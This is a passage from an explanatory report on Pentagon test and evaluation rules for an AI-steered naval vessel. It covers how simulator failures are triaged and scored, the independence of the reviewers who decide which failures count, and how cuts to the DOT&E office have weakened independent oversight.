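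The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires test teams to document a system's unexpected or emergent behaviour and to record the issues they discover, to inform later tests. In practice, testers should write down strange behaviour before they know whether the autonomy or the simulator produced it. The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI, so it seems to exclude a vessel that learned to steer through reinforcement learning.

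The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice. Its section on automated search says that an outlier may be an error, an anomaly or a situation that deserves attention. It adds that the method needs sufficiently representative models and can help testers choose live tests. A section on failure path testing, which examines sequences of events that lead to failure, warns about false alarms. It recommends documenting the cause of each failure and the steps needed to reproduce it, and reviewing past failures for patterns.

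The guidebook also recommends analysing simulated and live data together to find where the simulation differs from reality. All of this would help with triage, but neither section gives a procedure for deciding whether a particular failure came from the simulator.

The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and shows no change to DoDI 5000.98 since December 2024. It doesn't list the two manuals, so it doesn't show whether they have changed. The Department of War issued a new manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, in February 2026. More changes may follow, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended revising test policies to require iterative testing and the use of digital twins. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly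 agreed with five.

### Whether the rules cover exploratory searches

Manual 5000.102 applies to simulations that "deliver or support the delivery of results for record". DoDI 5000.98 defines results for record as simulation results that testers use in place of operational or live-fire test data to support decisions about buying a system. A weekend search that only looks for faults to pass on to developers therefore probably falls outside the manual, and the manual's rules on tracking errors and reusing data wouldn't formally apply unless the navy also used the same simulator to produce results for record.

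This changes if the navy uses the search as evidence of safety. Suppose a later search finds no collisions in daylight, and the test report cites this in place of sea trials. That looks like a result for record, so the simulator would first need accreditation or a waiver. The distinction is practical because testers can confirm a reported failure in other ways, but a finding of no failures is only as reliable as the simulator, the failure check and the search method.

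Another provision, in DoDI 5000.98, requires operational test agencies to independently verify, validate and accredit "any automated test capabilities" that supply data for operational evaluations. This would plausibly cover a failure search tool, including its scenario generator and failure check.

Some uses are harder to classify. The navy might use an exploratory search only to choose which scenarios to run for record, and that use could count as supporting the delivery of those results. The navy would do better to track simulator errors from the first search than to argue about the definition later. If it wants accreditation in two years, it will need a history of those errors, which would be much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

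### Who decides which failures count

Reliability testers face a similar problem with live trials. They may hold a scoring conference, where representatives of different organisations review the incidents from a trial and decide which count against the system. If the vessel has 12 incidents in 600 hours at sea and all of them count, it averages 50 hours between failures. If the representatives attribute six to test equipment and exclude them, the average doubles to 100 hours.

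The Department of Defense's instruction makes the programme's integrated test team responsible for developing formal scoring processes. The team includes operational testers, users, safety officers and intelligence representatives, and a subgroup evaluates reliability and maintainability. The programme manager charters the team, runs both deficiency trackers and holds the review boards. The manager is also responsible for delivering the system, which would be easier if a genuine failure were recorded in the wrong tracker.

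One safeguard is that operational test agencies report directly to the head of their military service, not to the programme manager. Another is a data authentication group, which analyses anomalies in the system, the instruments, the test data and the simulation results. Testers must keep the data it approves separate and unchanged. The group is the closest thing in the instruction to an official triage body, but for simulations its job is to authenticate results for record, so it might never see the output of an exploratory search. The 2025 guidebook adds that independent, government-owned simulations help separate an evaluation from the developer's goals.

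The navy also has to decide how many votes it takes to close a candidate. Suppose it appoints one reviewer each from the programme office, the fleet and the operational test agency. Each wrongly votes to close 20 per cent of genuine failures and rightly votes to close 80 per cent of artifacts, and their mistakes are independent. For the original 200 candidates, the expected results are:

| Votes needed to close | Genuine failures closed | Artifacts closed | Candidates left open |
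|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2 of 20 | 161 of 180 | 37 |
| All three | 0.2 of 20 | 92 of 180 | 108 |

Requiring all three votes nearly eliminates false dismissals but leaves almost half of the artifacts open. The navy could require unanimity for failures that might kill someone and a majority for the rest. Either rule works much less well if the reviewers aren't independent. If all three follow the same simulator expert, who makes mistakes at the same rate, they will close four of the 20 genuine failures whichever rule the navy chooses.

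### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the independent Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work before they reach troops. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves test plans, reviews plans for validating simulations, and does its own analysis of the results. It can therefore challenge a programme that blames too many failures on its simulator.

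In a memo dated 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to cut civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that the order cut the staff by more than half. Hegseth argued that the office was slowing the delivery of weapons. Former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts might speed up fielding but warned about the loss of independent oversight.

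A year later, GAO found that the cuts had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Work on a support contract had also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to replay a failure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that GAO warned troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

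DOT&E's coverage is particularly thin for programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026. If the vessel were on that route, DOT&E would probably not be reviewing its test plans. Coverage may already have been low before the cuts, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gap they caused. In fiscal 2024, the office received 10.6 million dollars specifically to expand its oversight of these programmes. Some of its staff told GAO they feared the military services could use the route to avoid certain tests.

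None of these accounts measures whether testers now dismiss more genuine failures. The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, which makes such mistakes harder for outsiders to discover. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the loss of transparency about weapons' safety and effectiveness (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).
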